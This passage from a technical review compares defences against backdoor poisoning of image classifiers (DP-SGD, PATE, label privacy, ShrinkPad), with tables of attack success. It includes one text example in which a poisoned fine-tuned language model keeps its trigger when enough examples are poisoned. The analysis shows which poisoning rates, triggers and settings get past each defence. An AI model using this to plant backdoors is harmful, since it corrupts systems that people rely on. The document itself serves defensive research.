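Huang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against actual triggers on harder images. They used CIFAR-10, their 30-class subset of ImageNet, and photographs of 30 people from VGGFace2, a face recognition dataset. They fixed the clipping bound at C = 1 and always used class 3 as the target label. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker controls 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, about 1,950 on ImageNet and about 450 on VGGFace2. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, both in per cent, for six of their nine noise levels.

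| Dataset and attack | No defence | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.9 / 100 | 89.8 / 100 | 81.0 / 100 | 69.8 / 100 | 52.5 / 100.0 | 44.2 / 14.6 | 35.2 / 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.1 / 98.3 | 90.0 / 92.6 | 80.9 / 81.0 | 68.1 / 72.5 | 53.1 / 20.7 | 45.3 / 14.2 | 36.5 / 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.3 / 98.6 | 87.8 / 87.1 | 81.0 / 80.6 | 66.9 / 72.8 | 52.1 / 39.8 | 41.6 / 39.1 | 32.7 / 39.8 |
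| ImageNet, BadNets | 80.2 / 90.5 | 56.0 / 97.0 | 55.0 / 87.3 | 51.4 / 25.4 | 39.3 / 7.5 | 32.3 / 14.5 | 23.7 / 31.3 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 82.1 / 95.6 | 55.1 / 84.2 | 54.2 / 86.1 | 50.1 / 89.4 | 37.0 / 87.1 | 31.6 / 84.2 | 22.3 / 82.2 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 81.0 / 96.2 | 53.3 / 96.1 | 51.5 / 97.0 | 47.7 / 98.6 | 29.7 / 96.5 | 22.1 / 93.5 | 15.2 / 58.1 |
| VGGFace2, BadNets | 91.5 / 88.1 | 86.0 / 99.9 | 60.8 / 6.6 | 43.6 / 17.8 | 17.6 / 22.1 | 10.2 / 48.9 | 6.6 / 31.6 |
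| VGGFace2, Blended | 93.4 / 98.9 | 85.3 / 97.7 | 58.0 / 98.5 | 43.3 / 100 | 13.3 / 53.2 | 9.3 / 53.5 | 6.5 / 21.4 |
| VGGFace2, WaNet | 91.4 / 98.8 | 83.6 / 95.2 | 54.0 / 30.9 | 33.9 / 99.8 | 9.4 / 74.0 | 6.4 / 80.8 | 6.4 / 52.2 |

On CIFAR-10, clipping alone lowered clean accuracy from 94.92% to 89.78% and left the BadNets attack success rate at 100%. Increasing the noise reduced clean accuracy long before it weakened the backdoor. At σ = 0.3, clean accuracy was only 52.48%, but the trigger still worked on 99.99% of images from classes other than the target. This is the order we would expect from the signal-and-noise calculation for a pattern on 2,500 images.

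Attack success then fell sharply, to 14.56%, as σ rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Clean accuracy dropped by only another 8 points, to 44.24%, but the model was by then of little use because it misclassified more than half of all ordinary images.

Blended and WaNet weakened more gradually. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone lowered the attack success rate by about 6 points for Blended and 12 for WaNet. Both rates then fell further as the noise rose to σ = 0.3, apart from a tiny increase for Blended at σ = 0.01. A faint overlay or a slight warp is probably harder to learn than a bright square, because its effect on the pixels depends on the picture underneath. Even for these attacks, no CIFAR-10 setting had both a clean accuracy above 54% and an attack success rate below 70%.

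On the ImageNet subset, most of the loss in clean accuracy occurred even without added noise. At σ = 0, Huang and colleagues measured clean accuracy 24 to 28 points lower than in ordinary training. Clipping shortens the updates, so a learning rate and 90-epoch schedule that suit ordinary training may leave the clipped model undertrained. The network may also have had to change, because a standard ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation. This rescales each image's features using statistics of the whole batch, so it doesn't work with DP-SGD, which needs a separate gradient for each image. The sweeps don't show how much each factor contributed.

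The type of attack mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.3, BadNets succeeded on 7.49% of triggered ImageNet images, Blended on 87.13% and WaNet on 96.45%. Blended used a random noise pattern on these images, and WaNet used a pixel-level jitter. Both triggers cover the whole image and are unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, which may make them easier to learn under noisy training than the BadNets trigger, a small logo in one place.

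Some of the results on faces are erratic. WaNet's success rate was 83.57% at σ = 0.01, fell to 30.85% at σ = 0.05, and then rose to 99.82% at σ = 0.1. Clean accuracy fell at each step, so a larger loss of accuracy did not reliably mean a weaker backdoor. Huang and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no measure of spread. With about 450 poisoned images, whether a model learns the trigger may depend partly on the random noise in that run, and small differences between neighbouring cells in the table probably mean little.

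### The number of poisoned images

The label-consistent attack allows a cleaner comparison, because Huang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with two poisoning rates and otherwise identical settings. The attacker alters 300 images at the 0.6% rate and 1,250 at 2.5%. They also varied how far the attacker may perturb each image before adding the patch, with a limit of 16 or 32 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy hardly differed between the four cases, so the first row of this table gives its range. The other rows give attack success, and all values are in per cent.

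| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.4–89.9 | 88.6–89.2 | 81.3–82.3 | 69.8–71.1 | 53.0–53.4 | 43.8–47.5 | 36.1–37.1 |
| Limit 16, 300 images | 88.8 | 88.2 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Limit 16, 1,250 images | 98.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Limit 32, 300 images | 98.3 | 98.4 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
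| Limit 32, 1,250 images | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 9.1 | 18.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

At σ = 0.05 and a perturbation limit of 16, attack success was 4.30% with 300 poisoned images and 99.42% with 1,250. Clean accuracy was similar, at 82.25% and 81.25%. Only the number of poisoned images differed, so the amount of noise that removed the backdoor with 300 poisoned images did not remove it when the attacker poisoned about four times as many.

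The run with 300 images is also DP-SGD's best result in any of the CIFAR-10 sweeps, but its clean accuracy was still about 12 points lower than with ordinary training. A defender who chose σ = 0.05 based on this result would have no protection against the larger attack, and wouldn't notice, because clean accuracy would look the same.

The larger perturbations made the backdoor slightly stronger in the runs without noise, but at σ = 0.1 with 1,250 images, attack success was 9.06% with the larger limit and 80.32% with the smaller one. Huang and colleagues don't explain this reversal, which could again be variation between runs.

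A recent experiment on text found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples, and repeated each run five times. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) inserted the meaningless word "cf" into film-review sentences and gave them the target label. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The model was not trained from scratch, so the result is only a parallel to the from-scratch experiments. With 67 poisoned sentences out of 67,349, DP-SGD at ε = 1 cut attack success from 98.93% to 1.96%. With 673 poisoned sentences, attack success was 50.19%, and with 3,367 it was 98.55%, almost as high as without a defence. Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 8 changed these figures by less than five percentage points.

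Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to the poisoned sentences' shared gradient direction. They conclude that testing at a single poisoning rate would either overestimate or underestimate the defence's effectiveness.

### Attack success without a backdoor

In several of Huang and colleagues' sweeps, attack success fell and then rose again as they added noise. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it rose from 14.56% at σ = 0.5 to 21.23% at σ = 0.7 and 32.27% at σ = 1. The classifier may have become so poor that it often predicted "cat" with or without the trigger, which is a simpler explanation than more noise restoring a backdoor that less noise had destroyed.

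An upper limit on such accidents follows from clean accuracy. Whenever the model gives the target label to an ordinary image from another class, it makes an error. If the clean accuracy is a and the target class makes up a share s of the test set, the rate of these accidents can be at most

(1 − a) / (1 − s).

An attack success rate above this limit shows that the trigger pushes images towards the target label, but a model with a lower rate may or may not have a backdoor.

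For BadNets on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.3, ordinary errors could produce an attack success rate of at most 52.8%, so the measured 99.99% must be due to the trigger. At σ = 1 this limit is 72%, so ordinary errors could account for all of the measured 32.27%. For WaNet on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was only 22.13%, but the attack success rate of 93.45% is above the limit of 80.6%, so it is also due to the trigger. For WaNet on VGGFace2 at σ = 0.7, the attack success rate of 86.98% is below the limit of 97%. The classifier there was right on just 6.10% of clean faces and may have given most of them the target label.

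Errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would not be enough to explain these figures, since at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 they would give "cat" to only 7.2% of the images from other classes. But the attacker has also made the target label more common, which is a reason to expect a damaged model to favour it. Changing the labels of 2,500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to "cat" raises the number of images with that label from 5,000 to about 7,250. On a 30-class dataset, the same poisoning rate makes the target label nearly two and a half times as common. A model that can no longer recognise what is in an image can still reduce its loss by predicting the most frequent label. In the extreme case, it would give every image the target label and have an attack success rate of 100% without having learned the trigger.

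The label-consistent attack leaves label frequencies unchanged, and its success rates at σ = 1 were between 7% and 16%, compared with 29% to 40% for the three attacks that change labels, at similar clean accuracy. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the label-consistent runs also had fewer poisoned images and may have left a weaker backdoor.

An easy, direct check would be to run the same images through the model without the trigger and count how many from other classes receive the target label. Subtracting that share from the attack success rate leaves the effect of the trigger. Huang and colleagues' sweeps don't include this check, so the low and middling success rates at high noise remain ambiguous.

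### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 disagree

Clipping at C = 1 removed the backdoor from Du and colleagues' digit classifier but left Huang and colleagues' BadNets backdoor intact on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues poisoned up to 3,000 images and Huang and colleagues 2,500, and both used a four-pixel trigger, so neither the number of poisoned images nor the trigger size can explain the difference. The experiments differed in several other ways.

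The difficulty of the task may affect how well clipping works against poisoned data. A small network learns most MNIST digits within a few epochs, after which their gradients are short. In ordinary training, the poisoned digits then have much longer gradients and make up a large share of each update. Clipping removes this advantage. On CIFAR-10, many clean images remain hard for a long time and also have long gradients. Clipping shortens these as well, so it may do little to reduce the relative weight of the poison. Hong and colleagues found that the difference in length between poisoned and clean gradients grows once a model has learned the clean data, which is consistent with this explanation.

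Task difficulty also explains why noise reduced clean accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5 and C = 1, clean accuracy was about 97% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why the network learned nothing about the trigger from 3,000 poisoned digits, ten in an average batch of 200.

The label scheme might explain the difference. In Huang and colleagues' attack, every image with the square is labelled "cat", so the network only has to raise the score for "cat" whenever the square is present. Du and colleagues' scheme changes each digit's label to the next digit, and no fixed addition to the scores can do this. To turn a 0 into a 1, the trigger must raise the score for "1" by more than the score for "0". To turn a 1 into a 2, it must raise "2" by more than "1", and so on up to 9. But a 9 with the trigger has to become a 0, so the trigger would also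 have to raise "0" by more than "9", which contradicts the other requirements. The network therefore has to learn a rule that depends on both the trigger and the digit.

Relabelling each marked digit as the next one also affects the gradients. A marked 0 strengthens the link from the trigger to "1" and weakens the link to "0", while a marked 9 strengthens the link to "0". Over all ten digits, these effects on the simple link between the trigger and each label largely cancel, but they add up when there is a single target label. The shifting scheme may also be harder for an undefended network to learn. Du and colleagues reached an attack success rate of only 47.85% with 300 poisoned digits, whereas Turner and colleagues needed about 75 images for the patch attack on CIFAR-10.

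Razmi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they trained a small network on MNIST from scratch and used a single target label. They put a 4-by-4 patch on half of the images of one digit, about 5% of the training set, and labelled them all as one other digit. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 98.92% and attack success was 100%. They describe the effects of DP-SGD on MNIST as very similar to those on CIFAR-10, where attack success fell as the noise increased. This suggests that clipping alone did not remove the backdoor, although it did for Du and colleagues, which favours the label scheme as an explanation. However, Razmi and colleagues used a patch four times as large, and all of their poisoned images came from a single digit.

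Training length is another possible explanation. Du and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with batches of 200, or 18,000 updates, while Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with batches of 128, or about 78,000 updates. If clipping only slows the learning of a trigger, the shorter run may have stopped before the network learned it. The loss figures show that the network had not learned the poisoned digits after 60 epochs, but not whether it would have learned them with more training.

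The networks also differed greatly in size, and Huang and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped their training images. None of these studies changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Repeating Du and colleagues' experiment with a single target label would test the effect of the label scheme, and training the original version for another 60,000 updates would test the effect of training length.

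## Controlled experiments on DP-SGD with pretrained features and better tuning

Huang and colleagues ran DP-SGD with small batches and a schedule designed for ordinary training. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) used settings better suited to private training and raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% without loosening the privacy budget. Much of the accuracy loss in the backdoor tests may therefore come from Huang and colleagues' settings rather than from DP-SGD itself.

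### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient as well as its length, an effect known as clipping bias. Suppose that in a batch of ten images, nine have a gradient of +1 along some direction and one has −10. The average is −0.1, but after clipping at C = 1 it is +0.8, so the model moves the opposite way.

Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, prove a limit on the error that clipping adds to the average gradient. If g is the true average gradient and s is the typical distance of individual gradients from it, the average clipped gradient equals λg plus an error no longer than 16λ · min(s, s²/C), for some positive number λ. In the ten-image example, s is 3.3, far more than the length of the average gradient, so clipping can reverse the gradient's direction. When the images' gradients are closer together,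 clipping mostly shortens the average gradient, and a higher learning rate can make up for that.

De and colleagues divide the clipped gradients by the clipping bound C so that C no longer affects the step size. They cite earlier findings that many small values of C work about equally well once the learning rate is adjusted, which suggests that noise does more harm than clipping bias. The same findings make it more likely that a poorly matched learning rate caused the accuracy loss that Huang and colleagues saw on ImageNet before they added any noise.

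De and colleagues found only a small penalty for using a larger network with DP-SGD. Several researchers had concluded that large networks don't suit the method, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At ε = 1, De and colleagues' 40-layer network reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their 16-layer network 56.8%. At ε = 8, the deeper network was ahead, with 81.4% against 79.5%. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) reports a measurement that helps to explain this. The gradient of one layer was concentrated in about 6 directions, while the noisy gradient was spread over about 480, so most of the noise lay in directions that carried little signal.

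DP-SGD does more damage with small batches. It adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. Larger batches also use more of the privacy budget at each step, which requires a higher σ, but the dilution outweighs this. At ε = 4, Shanmugam and colleagues needed σ = 0.88 for batches of 256 and σ = 2.49 for batches of 4,096. The average clipped gradient was 0.06 times as long as the noise with the small batches and 1.75 times as long with the large ones. Gaponov and colleagues found that the best batch size for private training was 10 to 100 times larger than for ordinary training.

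Removing batch normalisation, which doesn't work with DP-SGD, also lowers accuracy. De and colleagues replaced it with group normalisation, which rescales each image's features using that image alone. A pretrained network can instead keep batch normalisation, with its statistics frozen at their pretraining values. This gave significantly better accuracy than group normalisation in the certification experiments of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

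Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) also found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for common ones. A rare class contributes fewer gradients to the sum, but the amount of noise is the same. Its images also tend to have larger gradients once the model has learned the common classes, so clipping shrinks them more.

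Average clean accuracy can hide this damage. CIFAR-10's classes are the same size, but an attacker who relabels half the trucks makes correctly labelled trucks rarer. If accuracy on trucks then fell by 20 points, the average over all ten classes would fall by only two.

### How much better tuning recovers

De and colleagues made five changes in turn to a 40-layer network, all at ε = 8. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set and took the median of five runs.

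| Training method, with each change added to the last | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8 |
| Group normalisation | 66.3 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0 |
| Weight standardisation (rescaling the weights of each filter) | 71.2 |
| 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4 |
| Averaging the parameters over training | 79.7 |

The augmented copies are random crops and mirror images. Ordinary augmentation, with one random copy per image, made private training worse. De and colleagues instead average the gradients of each image's 16 copies before clipping, so each original image still contributes at most C and the privacy guarantee doesn't change.

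The same network exceeds 95% accuracy in ordinary training, so the gap was about 44 points at first. The five changes closed about 29 of them. The remaining 15 points are a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to DP-SGD itself at ε = 8 with these techniques, though further improvements could reduce that loss.

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 44%. A rough calculation with standard privacy accounting gives an ε above 30 at δ = 0.00001. The model was therefore much less accurate and much less private than De and colleagues', so its low accuracy is poor evidence of how much DP-SGD has to reduce accuracy.

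### Private accuracy since 2021

Tramèr and Boneh (2021), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, computed features with fixed wavelet filters instead of learning them from the private data. A small classifier trained on these features reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. This approach can't do much better, because the same classifier reaches only about 71% without any privacy. De and colleagues' networks were more accurate from ε = 3 upwards, but the fixed features were still better at ε = 1.

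Klause and colleagues then combined De and colleagues' techniques with an extra normalisation layer and reached 82.5% at ε = 8. Bao and Bindschaedler's survey and replication study, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), still lists this as the highest result without pretraining. The table gives the main results on the CIFAR-10 test set.

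| Method | Pretraining data | ε | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelet features | None | 1 | 60.3 |
| Fixed wavelet features | None | 3 | 69.3 |
| Tuned Wide-ResNet | None | 1 | 56.8 |
| Tuned Wide-ResNet | None | 3 | 70.7 |
| Tuned Wide-ResNet | None | 8 | 81.4 |
| Residual network with extra normalisation | None | 8 | 82.5 |
| Network pretrained on artificial patterns | Randomly generated images | 1 | 72.3 |
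| Fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 1 | 94.7 |
| Fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 8 | 96.7 |
| Fine-tuned large vision transformer | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7 |

Some newer results look better than they are. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1, but its method protects the training images and not their labels. BadNets, Blended and WaNet also change labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover these attacks. Shanmugam and colleagues improved on their own DP-SGD baseline by 20.9 points on one network, but their best result at ε = 4 was 50.3%, below the 73.5% that De and colleagues had reached at the same budget four years earlier.

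Pretraining on public images affects accuracy far more than any change to the optimiser. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) compared private methods for fine-tuning a small vision transformer at ε = 8. These methods reached between 92.3% and 93.8% on CIFAR-10, against 97.2% without privacy. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a new best result on CIFAR-10 from training a small network on synthetic features produced under differential privacy.

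Without pretraining, accuracy on harder datasets remains low. De and colleagues' network correctly classified 32.4% of images in the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset at ε = 8, and the best later figure that *DP-MicroAdam* cites is 39.2%. *DiSK* (2024), which filters noise out of successive gradients, also improved on De and colleagues' result.

Private fine-tuning loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10 partly because the dataset resembles ImageNet, as both contain photographs of everyday objects. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on retinal scans. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier, was 69.3 at ε = 1 and 83.6 without privacy. Large batches and augmented copies, which had helped on CIFAR-10, mostly did not help on these scans.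 Similarly, Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the original results of 11 published techniques for private training, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or networks.

### DP-SGD on frozen features

Razmi and colleagues tested DP-SGD against backdoors by freezing a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and training only a small classifier on its features. The classifier has about 527,000 parameters, so the noise vector that DP-SGD adds is less than a quarter as long as it would be for a full ResNet-18 at the same settings. Freezing also restricts the attacker, because poisoned images can change only how the classifier uses the features.

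As in their MNIST test, Razmi and colleagues' main attack adds a patch and a false label to half the images of one class, the base class. They describe this as poisoning 50% of the data, but the base class is only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the attacker alters 2,500 of 50,000 images. This is a poisoning rate of 5%, the same as in Huang and colleagues' tests. With no defence, clean accuracy was 91.24% and attack success was 98.1%. This success rate covers only triggered images from the base class, whereas Huang and colleagues count those from all nine non-target classes.

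DP-SGD did best against a weaker attack on 10% of the base class (500 images, or 1% of the training set). For each defence, Razmi and colleagues looked for the loosest privacy budget that kept attack success at or below 1%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ε | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67 | 2 | 140 |
| PATE | 85.02 | No privacy guarantee | 220 |
| ALIBI | 89.53 | 2 | 59 |
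| LP-2ST | 79.9 | 0.9 | 58 |

DP-SGD lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy. In the from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10, the smallest loss among settings that removed a backdoor was about 12 points, and that was against only 300 poisoned images. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee for 500 images at ε = 2, so this success goes well beyond what the theory guarantees.

Two things make this result less impressive. The undefended success rate of 98.1% is for the attack with 2,500 images, and an attack with a fifth as many might have planted a weaker backdoor even without a defence. Razmi and colleagues also chose ε = 2 by measuring attack success, which a real defender can't do.

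Razmi and colleagues fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the base class that the attacker poisoned. As this share grew, attack success rose but clean accuracy barely changed. DP-SGD and the two label-privacy methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST, stopped the attack almost completely when the attacker poisoned up to 10% of the class, but they lowered accuracy by about 10%.

Attack success followed a different pattern from the other runs when training combined heavy noise (σ = 5.6), a low learning rate and a small clipping bound. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could hardly learn ordinary images here but still learned the repeated, striking patch. The signal-and-noise calculation predicts this behaviour for a pattern that looks the same every time.

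They also tracked the loss during training. Without noise, the loss on poisoned images soon fell below the loss on clean images. At ε = 1, DP-SGD kept the loss on poisoned images higher in the early epochs, so they suggest stopping early, before the model fits those images. This is consistent with clipping and noise delaying a backdoor without preventing it.

### Why PATE worked best without noise

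PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) trains many models, called teachers, on separate parts of the private data. The teachers then label other images by vote, and a final model, the student, learns from those images. PATE adds noise to the vote counts to protect privacy.

Razmi and colleagues set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for the student and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers, giving each teacher 200 images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 10 of those 200 would carry the patch and the false label, and about 10 would be correctly labelled images from the base class. With so few examples, only some teachers learn the backdoor.

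The student's images also include poisoned ones, but PATE does not use their original labels. In the chosen CIFAR-10 setting, an image enters the student's training set only if at least 180 of the 200 teachers give it the same label. Suppose 120 teachers label a patched truck "cat" and 80 label it "truck". PATE discards the image, and the student never learns to connect the patch with "cat". Clear images without the patch are more likely to reach this threshold. Raising the threshold cut attack success with very little loss of accuracy.

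Noise interferes with this filter because it can push a split vote over the threshold, reject an image on which the teachers agree, or change the winning label. When Razmi and colleagues raised the noise level to 175, close to the total number of votes, accuracy dropped and ε was still 4. Against the attack with 2,500 images, PATE without noise gave the best combination of high accuracy and low attack success of any method they tried.

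PATE's success is therefore evidence for splitting the data and filtering by vote, rather than for differential privacy. Deep partition aggregation uses similar voting. PATE's filter depends on teachers disagreeing, so an attacker who poisons enough images to mislead nearly every teacher should get past it.

Even without noise, PATE had lower clean accuracy than DP-SGD and ALIBI against the weaker attack, probably because each teacher is trained on only 200 images and the student on at most 10,000.

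### Adding noise to labels

ALIBI and LP-2ST provide label differential privacy, which treats the images as public and protects only their labels, so they need less noise than DP-SGD. They might also stop a backdoor, since BadNets relies on many images with the same false label.

LP-2ST uses randomised response, in which the trainer keeps each label with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one. With K possible labels, the probability of keeping the original is e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). At ε = 1 and K = 10, this is 23%, so most labels would be wrong. LP-2ST therefore first trains a model on part of the data with noisy labels, then uses that model to narrow down the plausible labels for the rest. With two candidates left, the probability of keeping a label rises to 73%.

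The narrowing can also correct false labels. A patched truck still looks like a truck, so the first model may rank "truck" above "cat". If "truck" is the only candidate left, the second stage replaces the attacker's label with the right one. Making the first model's predictions more decisive improved accuracy and also lowered attack success, which surprised Razmi and colleagues, and they offer a similar explanation for it. At ε = 1 and a poisoning rate of 5%, LP-2ST had a clean accuracy of 78% and an attack success rate of 39%.

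ALIBI adds random noise to every label once, before training, then uses Bayesian inference at each training step to estimate the original label. Against the attack with 2,500 images, more noise lowered accuracy and attack success roughly in proportion, so no noise level gave a good compromise between accuracy and backdoor removal. Against the attack with 500 images, ALIBI had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods and took less than half as long as DP-SGD.

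Both methods have a weakness that Razmi and colleagues did not test. In a label-consistent attack, every label is already correct, so recovering the original label does not separate the trigger from the target class.

### Untested attacks and training methods

All of Razmi and colleagues' attacks use a patch and a false label, so their results don't show how well DP-SGD on frozen features would work against a faint overlay or a slight warp. If such a trigger barely changes the ImageNet features, the classifier can't learn it even without a defence. A trigger that changes them a lot might be as easy to learn as the patch.

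Frozen features may also be an unusually favourable case for DP-SGD, and its protection against backdoors may not extend to fine-tuning in general. When Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, attack success was still about 50% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Razmi and colleagues left out data augmentation because it weakens attacks and would have biased their comparison, but augmented copies gave De and colleagues their second-largest improvement. The two studies therefore tested different versions of DP-SGD, and no published study seems to have run a trigger attack against the full modern method. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* comes closest. Its experiments use 50 augmented copies of each image, but certify predictions instead of measuring how well an actual trigger works.

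Better tuning may not weaken a backdoor, because larger batches also reduce the noise relative to the trigger's signal. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 256 contains about 13 poisoned images and a batch of 4,096 about 205. With Shanmugam and colleagues' noise levels for ε = 4, and if the poisoned gradients line up perfectly, the trigger's signal at each step is about 15 times the noise in its direction for the small batch and 82 times for the large one. The larger batch allows only a sixteenth as many steps per epoch, which cuts its advantage over the epoch by a factor of four. The trigger's signal-to-noise ratio over the epoch would still be about 40% higher than with small batches, so a well-tuned DP-SGD model could regain much of its clean accuracy and still learn the backdoor.

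## Controlled experiments on shrinking and padding the input

ShrinkPad changes only the test images. It works if the trigger fails after moving a few pixels and losing some sharpness, and the classifier can still recognise the rest of the picture.

### How ShrinkPad moves a trigger

For a CIFAR-10 image, the defender chooses a shrink size k and resizes the image to 32 − k pixels on each side. ShrinkPad uses bilinear interpolation, so each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels in the original. It then places the smaller image at random on a black background, with left and top margins of 0 to k pixels each.

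The shrink size is the only important choice. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software collection of attacks and defences, uses k = 4 in its example.

A simpler variant always adds the black margin on the same sides. Suppose the defender shrinks the image by about 10%, to 29 pixels, and pads it at the bottom and right. A 3-by-3 patch in the bottom right corner then moves three pixels left, from columns 30–32 to columns 27–29, and three pixels up. It is also blurred, because its innermost column is now about 74% patch and 26% neighbouring picture.

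The weakness of fixed padding is that it moves different parts of the image by different amounts. A patch in the top left corner stays almost exactly where it was. Random padding removes this safe corner. If d is the left margin, a point x pixels from the left edge moves by

d − kx/32

pixels, and the same formula with the top margin gives the vertical movement. For k = 4, a patch at the right edge moves 4 − d pixels to the left.

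With k = 4 there are five possible margins in each direction, or 25 positions in all. One position returns a bottom right patch to its corner, and four, including that one, leave it within one pixel of its old place in both directions. If all positions are equally likely, these outcomes occur 4% and 16% of the time. With k = 2 there are only nine positions, and the figures rise to 11% and 44%.

### The original tests

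Li and colleagues based the defence on their finding that a BadNets patch often fails when it is moved two or three pixels. The patch was a 3-by-3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, with a poisoning rate of 25%. Darkening the grey pixels at test time also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them had no effect.

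They went on to test ShrinkPad against three attacks. All values in the table are in per cent.

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, k = 4 | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, k = 2 | Attack success, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, BadNets | 91.9 | 87.6 | 100 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| VGG-19, Blended | 91.5 | 88.3 | 100 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19, label-consistent | 91.3 | 87.5 | 95.6 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
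| ResNet-34, BadNets | 94.1 | 91.4 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34, Blended | 93.1 | 90.6 | 100 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34, label-consistent | 93.1 | 89.9 | 98.7 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

A four-pixel shrink removed almost all of the BadNets backdoor's effect. On VGG-19, it left an attack success rate of 1.6%. Even without a backdoor, a classifier with 87.6% clean accuracy would give the target label to about 1.4% of images from other classes if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels.

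The patch should return to its corner in 4% of cases, but the attack success rate was lower than that, so the shrunken patch must often have failed even in the right place. With a two-pixel shrink, the patch loses less sharpness and lands close to its corner more often. The measured attack success rates of 14.9% and 22.7% lie between the 11% of cases in which it returns exactly and the 44% in which it lands within a pixel.

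The label-consistent trigger survived the two-pixel shrink better, probably because it was symmetrical, with matching parts on the left and right of the image. A wider left margin moves the left part further from its edge but brings the right part closer to its own, so with k = 2 at least one of them always moves by a pixel or less horizontally.

An even simpler defence, mirroring each test image from left to right, cut attack success to about 1% for BadNets and Blended and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points. It had no effect on the label-consistent attack, again because the trigger is symmetric and looks the same when mirrored.

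Transformations that leave the trigger in place worked badly. Random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0 to 255 colour scale reduced ResNet-34's clean accuracy to 36.4%, and the BadNets attack still succeeded on every triggered image. Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation left attack success above 92% in every test.

Li and colleagues also found that the pixels that most affected the prediction for a triggered image were those of the patch. After a four-pixel shrink, they were mainly those of the object, and the image activated much the same parts of the network as a clean one. This suggests that the original label often returns once the trigger fails, but they did not report recovered accuracy.

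### The cost in clean accuracy

ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points in these tests. A four-pixel shrink reduces the picture to 77% of its original area, and black padding fills the rest. A network trained on full-sized pictures may misclassify the smaller objects, and bilinear interpolation also removes some of the fine detail that distinguishes similar classes.

The loss might have been larger with a different training procedure. Li and colleagues trained on random crops, adding a four-pixel border to each image and cutting out a 32-by-32 piece. Their networks had therefore already been trained on off-centre objects and on images with border strips along one or two edges, so only the smaller scale was new. For a network trained without such crops, the off-centre objects and borders would be new as well.

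### Triggers that cover the whole image

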